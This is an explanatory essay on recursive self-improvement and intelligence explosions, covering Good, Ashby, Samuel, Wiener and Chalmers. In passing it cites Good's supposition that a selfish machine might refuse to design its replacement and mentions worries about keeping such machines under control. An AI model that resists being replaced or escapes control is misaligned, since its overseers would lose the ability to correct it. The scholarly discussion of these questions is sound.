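# Can a system produce something more intelligent than itself?

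## The question and the terms it depends on

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid series of machines, each designing a more intelligent one. The phrase comes from the British statistician Irving John Good, who argued around 1960 that the first machine able to design good enough machines would start such a series. The more general question is whether any system (a person, a program, a company) can produce something more intelligent than itself, and whether the product can then do the same. Researchers now mostly study this as recursive self-improvement, meaning improvement that also raises the ability to make further improvements. For decades it was a subject for theorists, but many engineers now work on it. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) searched for papers on AI systems that take part in their own improvement. They found fewer than ten a quarter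 in early 2024 and roughly 500 in the second quarter of 2026, though their search favoured recent work.

### Good's argument

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that leaves human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Philosophers have since disputed that the explosion is certain, because a machine that is better than every human at designing machines may still be unable to design one more intelligent than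 itself.

The definition leaves open where the first such machine comes from, a question Good had considered years earlier. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, the text of a lecture at IBM, supposes that people design a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, and put it to work designing a better one. He doubted that a mechanical brain would be of much use until it neared some critical size, so he expected the world to pass quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones.

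Good's *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) describes the steps. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. For many times the expense, one could probably build a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, and spending a small percentage more would produce "the baby Newton and better". People would then educate the machine, explain to it how it was built, and have it design a bigger successor that was much cheaper to run for its size. In 1965 Good similarly wrote that if anyone could build a machine of ordinary human ability, doubling the cost would probably produce an ultraintelligent one. He expected the machine to be a large artificial neural network, which instructors would teach by positive and negative reinforcement, much as one teaches a child.

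In Good's picture, people make the first machine more intelligent than themselves, largely by enlarging something that already works, and the machine gets its knowledge from schooling. Only afterwards does it take over as designer. In a note to the 1962 essay, Good worried that a brain above a certain number of neurons might run into insuperable problems of organisation, as companies and countries can, but he still thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence has no ceiling. He guessed that the first machine more intelligent than people would arrive in 1978, but by 1965 he said only that it would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century.

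### Three claims that are easy to run together

A person who says that a system can produce something more intelligent than itself may mean any of three things.

- The artefact claim: a system can make a particular product, such as a proof, a program, a design or a winning move, that beats what the system could do directly.
- The successor claim: a system can make, or help to make, another system with greater general capability. General capability means how well a system does across a wide range of tasks, including tasks for which nobody prepared it. A modified version of the old system counts as a successor.
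- The recursion claim: the successor can do the same again.

Suppose a mathematician gives an unsolved problem to a language model (a program trained on a large amount of text to continue the text it receives). The model writes a thousand attempted proofs. A proof checker, which verifies each step mechanically, rejects 999 of them and accepts one. The accepted proof is new, and the model would almost certainly have missed it on a single attempt. That is enough for the artefact claim. But the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, have not changed, so if the mathematician poses the same problem in a new session, each attempt still has about a one in a thousand chance of success.

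Cases of this general kind go back at least to Good's 1962 essay, which mentions a program that proved the base angles of an isosceles triangle equal by treating the triangle as congruent to its own mirror image. Good thought some such proofs were better than those the programmers would have come up with, but he added that the programs had not yet produced much really original thought.

Now suppose a laboratory trains a new model on the accepted proof and on thousands of others that earlier models found. If the new model does better only on theorems of the same family, the gain is real but narrow, and the successor claim remains unproven. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same point about AI research, where a change to one component need not improve a system's general research ability. The design of a machine is the one kind of artefact that becomes a successor once somebody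 builds it. Good's argument is about this case, which is perhaps why it is easy to miss the difference between the claims there.

The recursion claim requires the new model to help make a third that is better still. Being better at most things does not guarantee that it can, because the ideas the third model requires may be harder to find than those behind the second. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky defined recursive self-improvement in the 2000s as improvement in a system's capacity to improve, as opposed to its performance on tasks. Good had a version of the idea in 1959. He wrote that an organisation learns if it modifies its procedure for reaching an aim in the light of experience and tends to improve it, and that it shows "learning of type II" if it likewise improves the way it modifies the procedure. An explosion also requires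 many quick rounds of such improvement.

Recent surveys divide the field in a similar but not identical way. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, distinguish local improvement, which ends with the episode; persistent adaptation, which carries a change into later use; and recursive development, which alters the procedures that generate and select future changes. Their scheme sorts changes by how long they last and what they affect, not by whether the system has become more capable overall, and they say that their dimensions are not levels of intelligence. For example, a model that saves its thousand best proofs for later use has adapted persistently, but it may have improved only at looking up proofs.

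### More intelligent by what measure

Only the artefact claim does not need a general measure of intelligence. A proof checker, for example, can check whether a proof is correct. But the claim that a successor is more intelligent than its maker requires a scale for comparing them.

The simplest scale for intelligence is performance over many tasks. Psychologists have long noticed that people who score well on one kind of mental test tend to score well on others. They call the common factor *g* and estimate it from scores on a range of tests. AI researchers do something comparable with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence* that most such tests measure what someone knows and can solve now, so a quick learner with little schooling scores poorly. Tests can also overrate a machine, because its developer can train it on the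 kind of problem they contain.

Legg and Hutter's own definition is that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They turn it into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here π is the agent and μ ranges over every environment a computer could simulate, each with its own rewards. V is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that generates μ, so simple environments count for more than complicated ones. No one can calculate the sum, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls the measure a theoretical definition unsuited to testing real agents directly. The weights also depend on which reference machine the programs are written for, a choice that *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) describes as highly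 nontrivial.

The formula does provide a continuous scale with a maximum. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), uses it loosely in this way. The agent with the highest possible score, which theorists call AIXI, is incomputable, so real machines can only approach that score from below. An endless series of successors, each better than the last, is therefore possible on this scale only if the gains in score eventually shrink towards zero. But the size of a gain in score tells us little about its practical importance, because the score is a weighted average over all environments, and a tiny gain could matter enormously in the few that people care about.

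In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given what was built into it, how much practice it has had and how much the tasks differ from that practice. If two systems have the same starting knowledge and the same practice, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled at tasks not known in advance. Chollet treats skill as an output of intelligence and rejects the idea that intelligence is an amount of performance. With unlimited practice, a system can become very skilled at any number of tasks and still generalise poorly.

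These measures can rank the same machine quite differently. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credited its model GPT-5.6 Sol with solving long-standing open problems in mathematics. The same model had scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in the tradition of Chollet's definition, in which players have to work out unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. Neither result refutes the other. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that Chollet's approach has a risk too, because a benchmark built around one class of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for that class rather than intelligence more broadly.

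It can also be unclear whether one is scoring a finished model or the learning procedure that produced it. Genewein and colleagues remark that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with a model's architecture and training method together, not with the finished model. A laboratory can produce a more capable model by feeding more data to the same algorithm, without improving the learning procedure.

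### Where the system ends

OpenAI also attributed Sol's low score to the benchmark's standard harness (the program that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back, also called a scaffold). This harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages as the record grew. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with the same weights. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI had an interest in this finding, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, later saw a similar effect. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) reported best scores for the newer model of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. In another set-up, Astra could write and run its own code, and ARC Prize told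 readers to take those results as "the combined performance of the model and its tools".

Good also faced the question of where one machine ends and another begins. In 1962 he wrote that a selfish machine might refuse to design its replacement, but that it could be allowed to improve itself by becoming larger. In the 1965 version, it does so by acquiring new equipment. He also wrote that if several machines communicated closely enough, whether they were one machine or several would be "a matter of definition".

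The answer can depend on what counts as part of the maker. If everything a maker builds counts, no product can surpass its maker. A person together with a chess program, for example, plays at least as well as the program. Genewein and colleagues take this to the extreme, where people could always match a superintelligence at any task by first building one and then asking it. Yet if only the bare brain counts, a person with pencil and paper already surpasses the same person without them. To avoid both results, Genewein and colleagues fix the comparison in advance by asking whether a machine reliably outdoes tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work for ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010.

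The proof from the earlier example comes out differently under each way of drawing the line.

| What counts as the system | Does the proof beat what the system could do directly? | Has the system changed? |
|---|---|---|
| The weights, with one attempt | Yes | No |
| The weights, a thousand attempts, the checker and a stored notebook | No, since finding such proofs is what this system does | Yes, if the notebook keeps the proof |
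| The laboratory, with its staff, data and computers | No | Yes, and more so if it trains the next model on the proof |

Each of these boundaries is valid, but a comparison between maker and successor means little unless both get the same tools, computing time and access to data, or someone states how these differ.

Collaborators raise the same difficulty. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) takes the whole research and development system as its unit, meaning the models that do research and the processes that generate, evaluate, train and deploy their successors. That unit is sensible for forecasting, but it makes a better successor the joint work of people and machines, so the model does not automatically deserve the credit. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* therefore asks anyone who claims autonomous self-improvement to specify how much human involvement remains, and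 where. In nearly all the work that Chen and colleagues surveyed, an automatic signal guides the improvement while people audit the results and decide what to deploy.

### How people train a language model

Most of the recent evidence concerns language models. Such a model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In the first stage, pre-training, engineers run the network over an enormous body of text, most of it by human authors. After each batch of predictions a program adjusts the weights slightly so that the tokens that actually came next would have had a higher probability. In symbols, training lowers the quantity

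$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_{\theta}(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

where θ stands for the weights and x_t for the token at position t. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half adds about 0.7 to the sum; one to which it gave a hundredth adds about 4.6. Truth and skill appear nowhere in the formula. They come in indirectly, because predicting the next line of a correct calculation is easier for a network that can do the calculation.

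Engineers often then train the model on a smaller set of worked examples, followed by reinforcement learning on scored answers. The model writes, say, sixteen answers to one problem, and a verifier scores each of them. The verifier may be a proof checker, a set of tests for a program, a stored solution, or a second model trained to imitate human ratings. If two of the sixteen answers are right, the update makes the steps in those two more probable and the steps in the other fourteen less probable. The successful answers can be ones that no person has ever written. The model imitates outside text in pre-training, but in reinforcement learning it learns from its own answers, using scores that come from outside unless the model is also its own judge.

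This resembles Good's 1962 recipe for training a machine like a baby, which combined demonstration with reinforcement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes that model as the product of long work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment (making a model do what people intend). According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 finds that developers increasingly get their improvements from refining models after the initial training.

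When training ends, developers normally freeze the weights. A model can appear to learn within a conversation, but only because it rereads the earlier text each time it adds more. Chen and colleagues describe an exception, test-time training, in which the weights change while the model is in use. Otherwise, the new proof can alter a model's weights only if somebody trains the model on it, either as more text to predict or as an answer to reinforce.

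## Whether a machine can return more than its maker put in

Even someone who accepts that an ultraintelligent machine is conceivable may doubt that people could build one, because a machine seems able to return only what its maker put into it. This idea is much older than computers. In the third of his *Meditations* (1641), René Descartes took it as obvious that a cause contains at least as much reality as its effect. He used this principle to argue that God exists, since he had the idea of an infinite being and, as a finite being, could not have been the source of that idea.

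Descartes's scale of reality has only three levels, with an infinite being at the top, then finite things, then their qualities. People and computers are both finite things, so his principle does not by itself rule out a machine more intelligent than its maker. To rule that out, one would have to add that a cause cannot pass on more intelligence than it has. Many causes produce more of other quantities than they have, as when a match starts a forest fire. Descartes could reply that he meant the total cause, which includes the forest, but then his principle would limit a machine only to what its maker and everything else that shaped it contain together.

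Ada Lovelace applied a similar thought to computing in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine had no pretensions to originate anything and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". This doesn't require the maker to know the result in advance. Anyone who can write down a procedure for the digits of π can order the ten-thousandth digit without knowing what it is.

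The IBM engineer Arthur Samuel held a version of the objection even after writing a program that, by his own account, learned to play checkers better than he did. In a 1960 reply to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, reproduced with cuts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine has no will and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are either the programmer's own or derived from them by rules the programmer laid down.

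Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, had already answered Lovelace. He wrote that machines often surprised him, and that people find this hard to believe because they assume that a mind that grasps a fact also grasps everything that follows from it. He also thought that a machine might learn. An idea put into an ordinary machine draws one response and then dies away, like the sound of a struck piano string. A neutron entering a small atomic pile causes a disturbance that also fades, but in a large enough pile the disturbance keeps growing. Turing asked whether minds and machines also have a critical size, but he did not claim to have proved that machines do. He proposed testing this by writing a program that resembles a child's mind and educating it.

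Much of the disagreement comes from the phrase "put in". It may mean only that a machine's program and inputs determine whatever it does. That is true of any deterministic machine, but it doesn't limit how good the output can be. The rules of chess, for example, already determine which first moves are best, and nobody has worked out which they are. The phrase may also mean that the maker must already know, or be able to do, whatever the machine does. That would limit the output, but it is false, since computers have calculated digits of π that their programmers didn't know and couldn't have worked out by hand. The objection seems plausible because the first claim is true, but it needs the second to show that a machine can't surpass its maker.

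### Ashby's selection amplifier

Surprise is a weak reply, though, since a broken machine can be surprising too. In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby tried to show how a machine could solve problems better than its designer. He took seriously the objection that a device can select only what its designer made it select, and so seems unable to do more than the designer can.

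Ashby first argued that solving a problem is a matter of selection, and that producing candidates is easy. He took an equation of 13 symbols, each chosen from 50 possibilities, and calculated that 73 yes-or-no signals are enough to write it, because 50¹³ is about 2⁷³. If a molecule's turns to left and right after each collision count as such signals, the molecules in one cubic centimetre of air produce the equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. No one learns any mathematics from this, because nothing picks the equation out from the nonsense around it. Likewise, nothing separates correct equations from nonsense when a child doodles symbols. As the child learns mathematics, they write fewer things because they leave out the wrong ones.

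The amount of selection depends on how many alternatives the selector had. Choosing one of *N* equally likely things is a selection of log₂ *N* bits, where one bit is a choice between two. Ashby imagined that he needed a plumber and knew of only two, Brown and Green. He decides on Green, and his secretary looks up Green's number among the 50,000 in the directory:

$$\log_2 2 = 1 \text{ bit}, \qquad \log_2 50{,}000 \approx 15.6 \text{ bits}$$

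Since 2¹⁵ is 32,768 and 2¹⁶ is 65,536, the number of bits lies between 15 and 16. Both have selected Green, but the secretary has selected him from a much larger set, so a one-bit choice has brought about a 15.6-bit one.

Ashby explained how this is possible by comparing it with the amplification of power. A medieval engineer who knew levers and pulleys could rightly have said that no machine worked by a man puts out more work than he puts in. Yet a stoker keeps all the wheels of a factory turning by shovelling coal. His muscles supply the energy to lift the coal into the furnace, and the coal releases much more energy of its own when it burns. Energy is conserved at both stages. Similarly, a designer can make a small selection that brings in something else to do most of the selecting. A gardener who chooses a sieve does not have to pick each stone out of the soil, and directors who appoint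 a personnel manager leave the choice of staff to the manager.

Ashby had built a small machine of this kind, the Homeostat. It had four boxes of components that acted on one another, and four needles. The machine came to rest only when all the needles were stable at the centre. A bystander could set the connections in any way. If the needles then moved away from the centre, the machine changed the conditions inside the boxes, drawing on about 300,000 combinations from a table of random numbers, until one brought the needles back. Ashby had specified what counted as success and supplied the random combinations, but he had not worked out which would succeed.

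Critics could object that such a search takes too long. Ashby estimated that finding the best next two moves in a chess position, with ten men on each side and about six moves for each man, means examining roughly 6⁴⁰ possibilities. At a million a second, this would take nearly a billion billion years. He replied that this is an upper limit and that most real problems have structure to exploit. One can search a model instead of the thing itself, as Leverrier and Adams did when they located Neptune in a few months with pencil and paper. One can also use past experience to rule out regions where a solution is unlikely.

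The largest saving comes when the parts of a solution can be found separately. Suppose that a solution has a thousand components with a hundred possibilities each. Testing every combination, as against every component on its own, requires

$$100^{1000} = 10^{2000} \quad \text{trials, as against} \quad 1000 \times 100 = 100{,}000.$$

At one trial a second, searching component by component takes a little over a day, while checking all the combinations would be infeasible on any computer. A search in which each answer halves the remaining possibilities is at the other extreme from blind search, and needs only 16 answers to find one number in Ashby's directory. Ashby had no proof that the social and economic problems he most wanted to solve can be split into components that can be searched separately, but he gave reasons for hoping so and concluded that the method might work.

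The editor's introduction to the chapter concludes that a machine can easily show more intelligence than its designer, to the extent that the essence of intelligence is selection. That is a large condition, because the Homeostat is more selective than Ashby only about the settings of four boxes. General capability requires good selection across many kinds of problem, including unfamiliar ones. Each kind needs some way to tell better answers from worse ones, which Ashby's designer supplies by hand, one problem at a time. His argument therefore supports the artefact claim well but only begins to support the successor claim.

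### Where the extra selection comes from

Ashby did not dwell on where the extra selection in the telephone example comes from. If someone shuffled all the numbers in the directory, the secretary would still pick one of 50,000, but almost certainly the wrong one. Whoever compiled the directory supplied the additional 14.6 bits of useful selection. A selection amplifier needs a source of selection to draw on, just as the stoker needs coal.

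At a 1952 Macy conference, one of a series of small meetings on cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), Ashby argued that a machine escapes the limits of its designer if it varies its behaviour at random and gets feedback from the results. The engineer Julian Bigelow answered that randomness adds no information.

Bigelow was right about randomness by itself. A random source can produce a winning chess move, but it produces losing moves just as readily and provides no way to tell them apart. But Ashby's machine also had feedback. Suppose it makes a random change to its play, plays a hundred games before the change and a hundred after, and keeps the change if it wins more often afterward. It is then using the results of the games to select among changes that the noise produced. Information theory limits how much the machine can learn from each result, but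 it does not require the designer to have known the result beforehand.

Ashby's journal paper of the same year, *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?*, attributes the extra design to the environment. According to the introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, the paper argues that a person can build a machine that uses information from its own experience, and that such a machine can eventually show more design than the person put in. Its true designer is then the person together with the environment. The introduction connects this with the argument from design for God's existence, which assumes that no machine could show more design than its maker gave it.

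This seems to be the best reply to the objection, and it preserves a weakened form of Descartes's principle. The machine may not exceed its total cause, but its maker is only part of that cause. However, the reply does not apply to a machine cut off from any environment, with nothing to test its guesses against.

### Samuel's checkers program

*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) reports that a computer can learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine time, to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program. Samuel deliberately did not give the program standard openings or other human knowledge of how to play.

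The program chose a move by looking ahead, normally at least three moves and sometimes as many as 20, and giving each resulting position a score. It assumed that its opponent would always pick the reply that was worst for it. The score was a weighted sum,

$$S = \sum_i w_i f_i,$$

in which each *f* measures some feature of the board, such as mobility, and each *w* is the weight of that feature. Samuel supplied 38 features, of which the program used 16 at a time, and left it to find the weights, including whether a given feature was good or bad. He fixed one thing himself: having more pieces than the opponent is good.

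To learn, the program needed a way to test its weights, but the only measure it had was the score those same weights produced. Samuel's solution relied on the fact that looking ahead makes up for a poor scoring formula. The program stored its score for a position, played on, and compared that score with the one it got by looking ahead from the new position. If the new score was higher, the old one had probably been too low, so the program gave more weight to the features that had counted in the old position's favour and less to those that had counted against it. Over many moves, its immediate scores came to resemble the results of its slower search.

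Samuel noticed that the program could have made the two scores agree perfectly by scoring something irrelevant that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board. The fixed term for pieces prevented this. The rest of the learning depended on this small contribution from Samuel.

For practice, the program played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after each move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. When Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. When Alpha had done badly three times, the program set Alpha's most important weight to zero in case it was stuck. In the first test of 28 games, which started with equal weights, Alpha played extremely poorly for seven games and still rather badly for the next seven. By the end, people called it a better-than-average player, though it could not yet win an ending with two kings against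 one in a double corner.

Samuel also tried plain memorisation, using a separate version of the program that stored about 53,000 positions with their scores. When a stored position came up again, the program could in effect look further ahead. It learned to play openings very well, but its middle game was not much better than before. Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice.

Accounts of how well Samuel's checkers program played vary widely. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, put it at the level of a good county player, far above Samuel himself, and thought it had helped to discredit the cruder forms of the doctrine that "you only get out what you put in". The public came to think it was much stronger than that after it won a game in 1962 against Robert Nealey, whom IBM billed as one of America's foremost players. University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*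 quotes a history by Jonathan Schaeffer, who analysed the game with the much stronger checkers program Chinook. Nealey was not a recognised master, and he lost the game from a drawn position by blundering. The program later made a terrible blunder too, but Nealey did not take advantage of it. Nealey won the rematch with one win and five draws, and in 1966 the program lost all eight of its games against the two contenders for the world championship.

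Samuel's program surpassed its maker, who was not very good at checkers, but did not come close to the best human players. Its features also reflected his limits. He admitted that he could not define some of the concepts experts seemed to use, and he had found no satisfactory way for the program to invent features for itself. In a draft epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1983), he recalled that this kind of learning was quick at first but soon approached a plateau. A later version seemed promising until players below master strength found its weak spots and steered games toward them. He called its improvement "more a triumph of brute speed" than a sign of merit in the method. Modern systems that learn by self-play have since far surpassed the best human players, so the plateau was a limit of Samuel's design, not of learning machines in general.

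### What Samuel and Wiener disagreed about

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, used these checkers programs as his main example in rejecting the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody put into it. He wrote that after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, the programs were markedly better than their programmer. He also wrote that they showed originality in their tactics and even in how they weighted their strategy, although they could consider only a fixed list of factors.

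Samuel's own paper had reported much the same result a year earlier, but his objection was about intentions. The program tried to win because Samuel had made extra pieces count in its favour. Samuel noted that if he had reversed the sign of that one term, the program would have learned to play a better and better game of give-away checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces. In either case, the program's aim came from him. He could consistently hold that a program gets its goals from its programmer and pursues them more skilfully than the programmer could.

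That does not answer Wiener's argument, because he was mainly worried about control. Wiener allowed that people may in principle always come to understand what a machine does, but understanding it may take them much longer than the machine takes to act. In his example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may do as programmed and still bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before the owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier. Samuel was still unpersuaded two decades later, when he accused Wiener of an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation in comments on his work (Samuel, 1981).

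Wiener had the stronger argument about intelligence. If a machine outplays its programmer, the programmer is not the better player just because they chose the game.

### Evolution as a precedent

Biological evolution is the oldest case of a process that produced something more intelligent than itself. Natural selection has no foresight or understanding of brains, yet it produced humans from ancestors that had no brains. Parents, too, sometimes have a child more intelligent than either of them without knowing how a brain works. Biological reproduction was also the model for the mathematician John von Neumann. According to the University of Auckland's *The New Machine*, he set out in the late 1940s to design an automaton that could make another as complex as itself or more so.

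Ashby saw "the closest formal similarity" between his mechanical selection and Darwin's. Mutation supplies variants without regard to their usefulness, and survival and reproduction select among them. The environment again provides information that the process lacked at the start. For example, a moth population's genes may not at first reflect the fact that birds can easily see pale moths on dark bark, but they do after enough generations of moths being eaten.

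William Dembski, a mathematician and advocate of intelligent design, and the engineer Robert Marks gave the opposite view a mathematical form in *Conservation of Information in Search* (2009) and later work. Let *p* be the probability that a blind search finds its target, and *q* the probability that some better search finds it. They call the difference, measured in bits, active information:

$$I_{+} = \log_2 \frac{q}{p}$$

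In Ashby's directory, a blind guess finds Green's number with probability 1/50,000, so a search that succeeds half the time has log₂ 25,000, or about 14.6 bits, of active information. Dembski and Marks ask where that information came from. If someone picks the search itself at random from all possible searches, without favouring any target, it does no better on average than a blind guess. At most one in 25,000 searches can therefore succeed at least half the time, since otherwise the average would be higher. In general, if a blind guess succeeds with probability *p*, at most a fraction *p*/*q* of searches reach the success rate *q*, and finding one blindly takes at least as many bits of information as it provides. Dembski and Marks conclude that a successful search only passes on information that already existed, and for evolution Dembski takes the ultimate source to be an intelligent designer.

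The arithmetic is sound, and critics have mostly attacked its application to biology. The biologist Joe Felsenstein and the computer scientist Tom English replied that most of the possible searches in the pool don't use fitness at all. Organisms that reproduce, vary and differ in fitness already do far better than a typical member of that pool. Ordinary physics also tends to give small genetic changes small effects, so a slightly better variant often leads towards a still better one. Ashby made a similar point in 1956. He wrote that evolution would have been far slower if continuity were less common in nature, and that stockbreeders get faster results where the relation between genes and traits is continuous.

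One can still ask why the world is regular enough for such a search to succeed, but the answer doesn't affect whether a machine can exceed its maker, because the machine works in the same regular world. Even if every bit of active information has to come from somewhere, it need not come from the designer. A laboratory that tests a machine's ideas by experiment draws on facts that nobody in the laboratory knew. On this reading, conservation of information is close to Ashby's 1952 conclusion.

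Evolution is therefore good evidence that an unintelligent process can produce intelligence, at least for anyone who does not believe a designer guided it. It is much weaker evidence that an intelligent designer can do the same on purpose, or quickly. Natural selection took more than three billion years and an enormous number of organisms, and it had no specification to meet. An engineer has some advantages, such as the ability to reason about a design before building it, which is why Turing hoped that educating a child machine would be faster than evolution. But an engineer can run far fewer trials. The evidence is also biased, because only beings whose evolution succeeded can ask the question. They would find a success in their own past even if evolution had failed to produce intelligence on nearly every other planet with life.

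## Whether Good's conclusion follows from his premises

Suppose people do build a machine more intelligent than themselves. To test whether Good's explosion would then follow, the philosopher David Chalmers restated the argument in steps, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion can see what they have to deny. The core of the argument in *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) is roughly as follows.

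1. People design a machine, M, that is more intelligent than they are.
2. M is therefore better than people at designing machines.
3. So M can design a machine more intelligent than the best that people can design.
4. People designed M, so M is no more intelligent than the best that people can design.
5. So M can design a machine more intelligent than M.
6. The same reasoning applies to that machine and to each of its successors.

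Step 5 follows from steps 3 and 4. Step 3 is less secure, because a better designer may only reach the same design sooner. Nobody, however intelligent, can improve on perfect play at noughts and crosses. Similarly, if people had already found the best possible design for a mind, M could not improve on it. Chalmers thinks this unlikely, because it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to come close to the upper limit of intelligence.

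The steps also leave out how much better each machine is. If people score 100 and M scores 110, the argument shows only that M can design a machine that scores more than 110, which could mean 110.001. Chalmers therefore adds a stronger assumption, the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. M is 10% more intelligent than people, so the best machine it can design must be at least 10% more intelligent than the best that people can design. That machine scores at least 121, the next at least 133, and the 49th in the series more than a hundred times the human score. The thesis only has to hold for some type of machine that people can build, and for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

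Chalmers has a separate argument for getting to M. He expects people to reach human-level AI by an "extendible" method, one that they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Having children is not extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a human brain into a computer isn't either, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy is no more intelligent. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution probably are extendible.

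### One person and a research community

Good compares his machine with any one person, and Chalmers compares his with the most intelligent human, but no one person could build such a machine. Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, points out that new machines come from a large system of people and advanced tools, some of which already do calculations no human could. The chip maker Intel is one of his examples.

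Step 2 therefore fails. A machine might be a better engineer than anyone at Intel and still be unable, on its own, to design and manufacture one of Intel's chips. A whole community makes the chip, and a machine can be better than each member of that community without being better than all of them together. Chalmers's formal version has the same problem. He calls the first machine of greater than human intelligence AI₁ and its creator AI₀, and measures later progress in steps at least as large as the difference between the two. If AI₀ is a community, a machine can be more intelligent than any individual human while that difference is zero or negative.

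The obvious repair is to run many copies of M. A company that can afford ten thousand copies has a research community in which every member is better than the best human engineer. This seems to me a good repair in principle, but it changes the argument, because the explosion now can't start until someone can run enough copies and the copies can divide up the work and correct one another's mistakes, which is harder if they share blind spots.

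### Machines that come from training

According to step 4, people designed M, but if M is anything like a language model, they designed its training procedure and not its weights. Chalmers allows for this when he says that people could improve a learning algorithm or extend the learning process. Only the first depends mainly on ingenuity. If M is better than its predecessors because its makers spent a hundred times as much on training, M's talent for design does not provide the money for the next hundredfold increase. M could still help, for example by finding an algorithm that needs less data or by designing cheaper chips, but how much it can help depends on how far a lack of ideas is limiting progress. Similarly, a child who grows up more intelligent than both parents may have no better way of producing gifted children than they had.

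Training could also produce a series of better machines in a way that doesn't depend on Good's argument. If larger training runs keep working, people can keep making more intelligent successors whether or not any of the machines is good at design. Each new machine would be another example of the successor claim, but the recursion claim could still be false.

### How large each improvement is

Chalmers himself gives an example of how the proportionality thesis might fail. A 10% increase in intelligence might yield only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine in this series designs one more intelligent than itself, so steps 5 and 6 are true throughout. Yet the total approaches a ceiling:

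$$1.1 \times 1.05 \times 1.025 \times 1.0125 \times \cdots \approx 1.214$$

| Generation | Gains that halve each time | Constant gains of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.100 | 1.100 |
| 2 | 1.155 | 1.210 |
| 3 | 1.184 | 1.331 |
| 5 | 1.206 | 1.611 |
| 10 | 1.213 | 2.594 |
| 50 | 1.214 | 117.4 |

Even a series without a ceiling need not explode. If the gains are 10%, then a half, a third, a quarter of 10%, and so on, the total eventually passes any number. But it takes more than 600 generations to double, and about 6 × 10¹⁹ to increase a hundredfold.

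Faster hardware doesn't remove the limit on intelligence. Chalmers imagines a machine that takes two years to produce a successor twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. That successor does the same in one year, and so on. If physics set no limits, there would be infinitely many generations within four years. But if each gain in intelligence were half the previous one, the total increase over those four years would be only 21%. Chalmers replies that a limited increase in intelligence combined with a large increase in speed would still have some of the effects of an explosion. That is plausible, since a slightly superhuman researcher who does a century's work in a week would matter a great deal.

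The numbers also depend on the scale. Suppose that a machine gets 10% of the steps in a long task wrong, its successor 5% and the next 2.5%. The share of steps done correctly rises from 90% to 95% to 97.5% and can never pass 100%. But the average number of steps up to the first error doubles each time, from 10 to 20 to 40. Chalmers concedes that for almost any measure on which his argument succeeds, there is a rescaled one on which it fails. He therefore restricts it to measures that fit our intuitive idea of intelligence, and he also offers a version without any general measure. That version assumes that some capacity, such as programming, improves the ability to create systems with more of the same capacity, and that an increase in this capacity comes with increases in others that people care about, such as the ability to do science.

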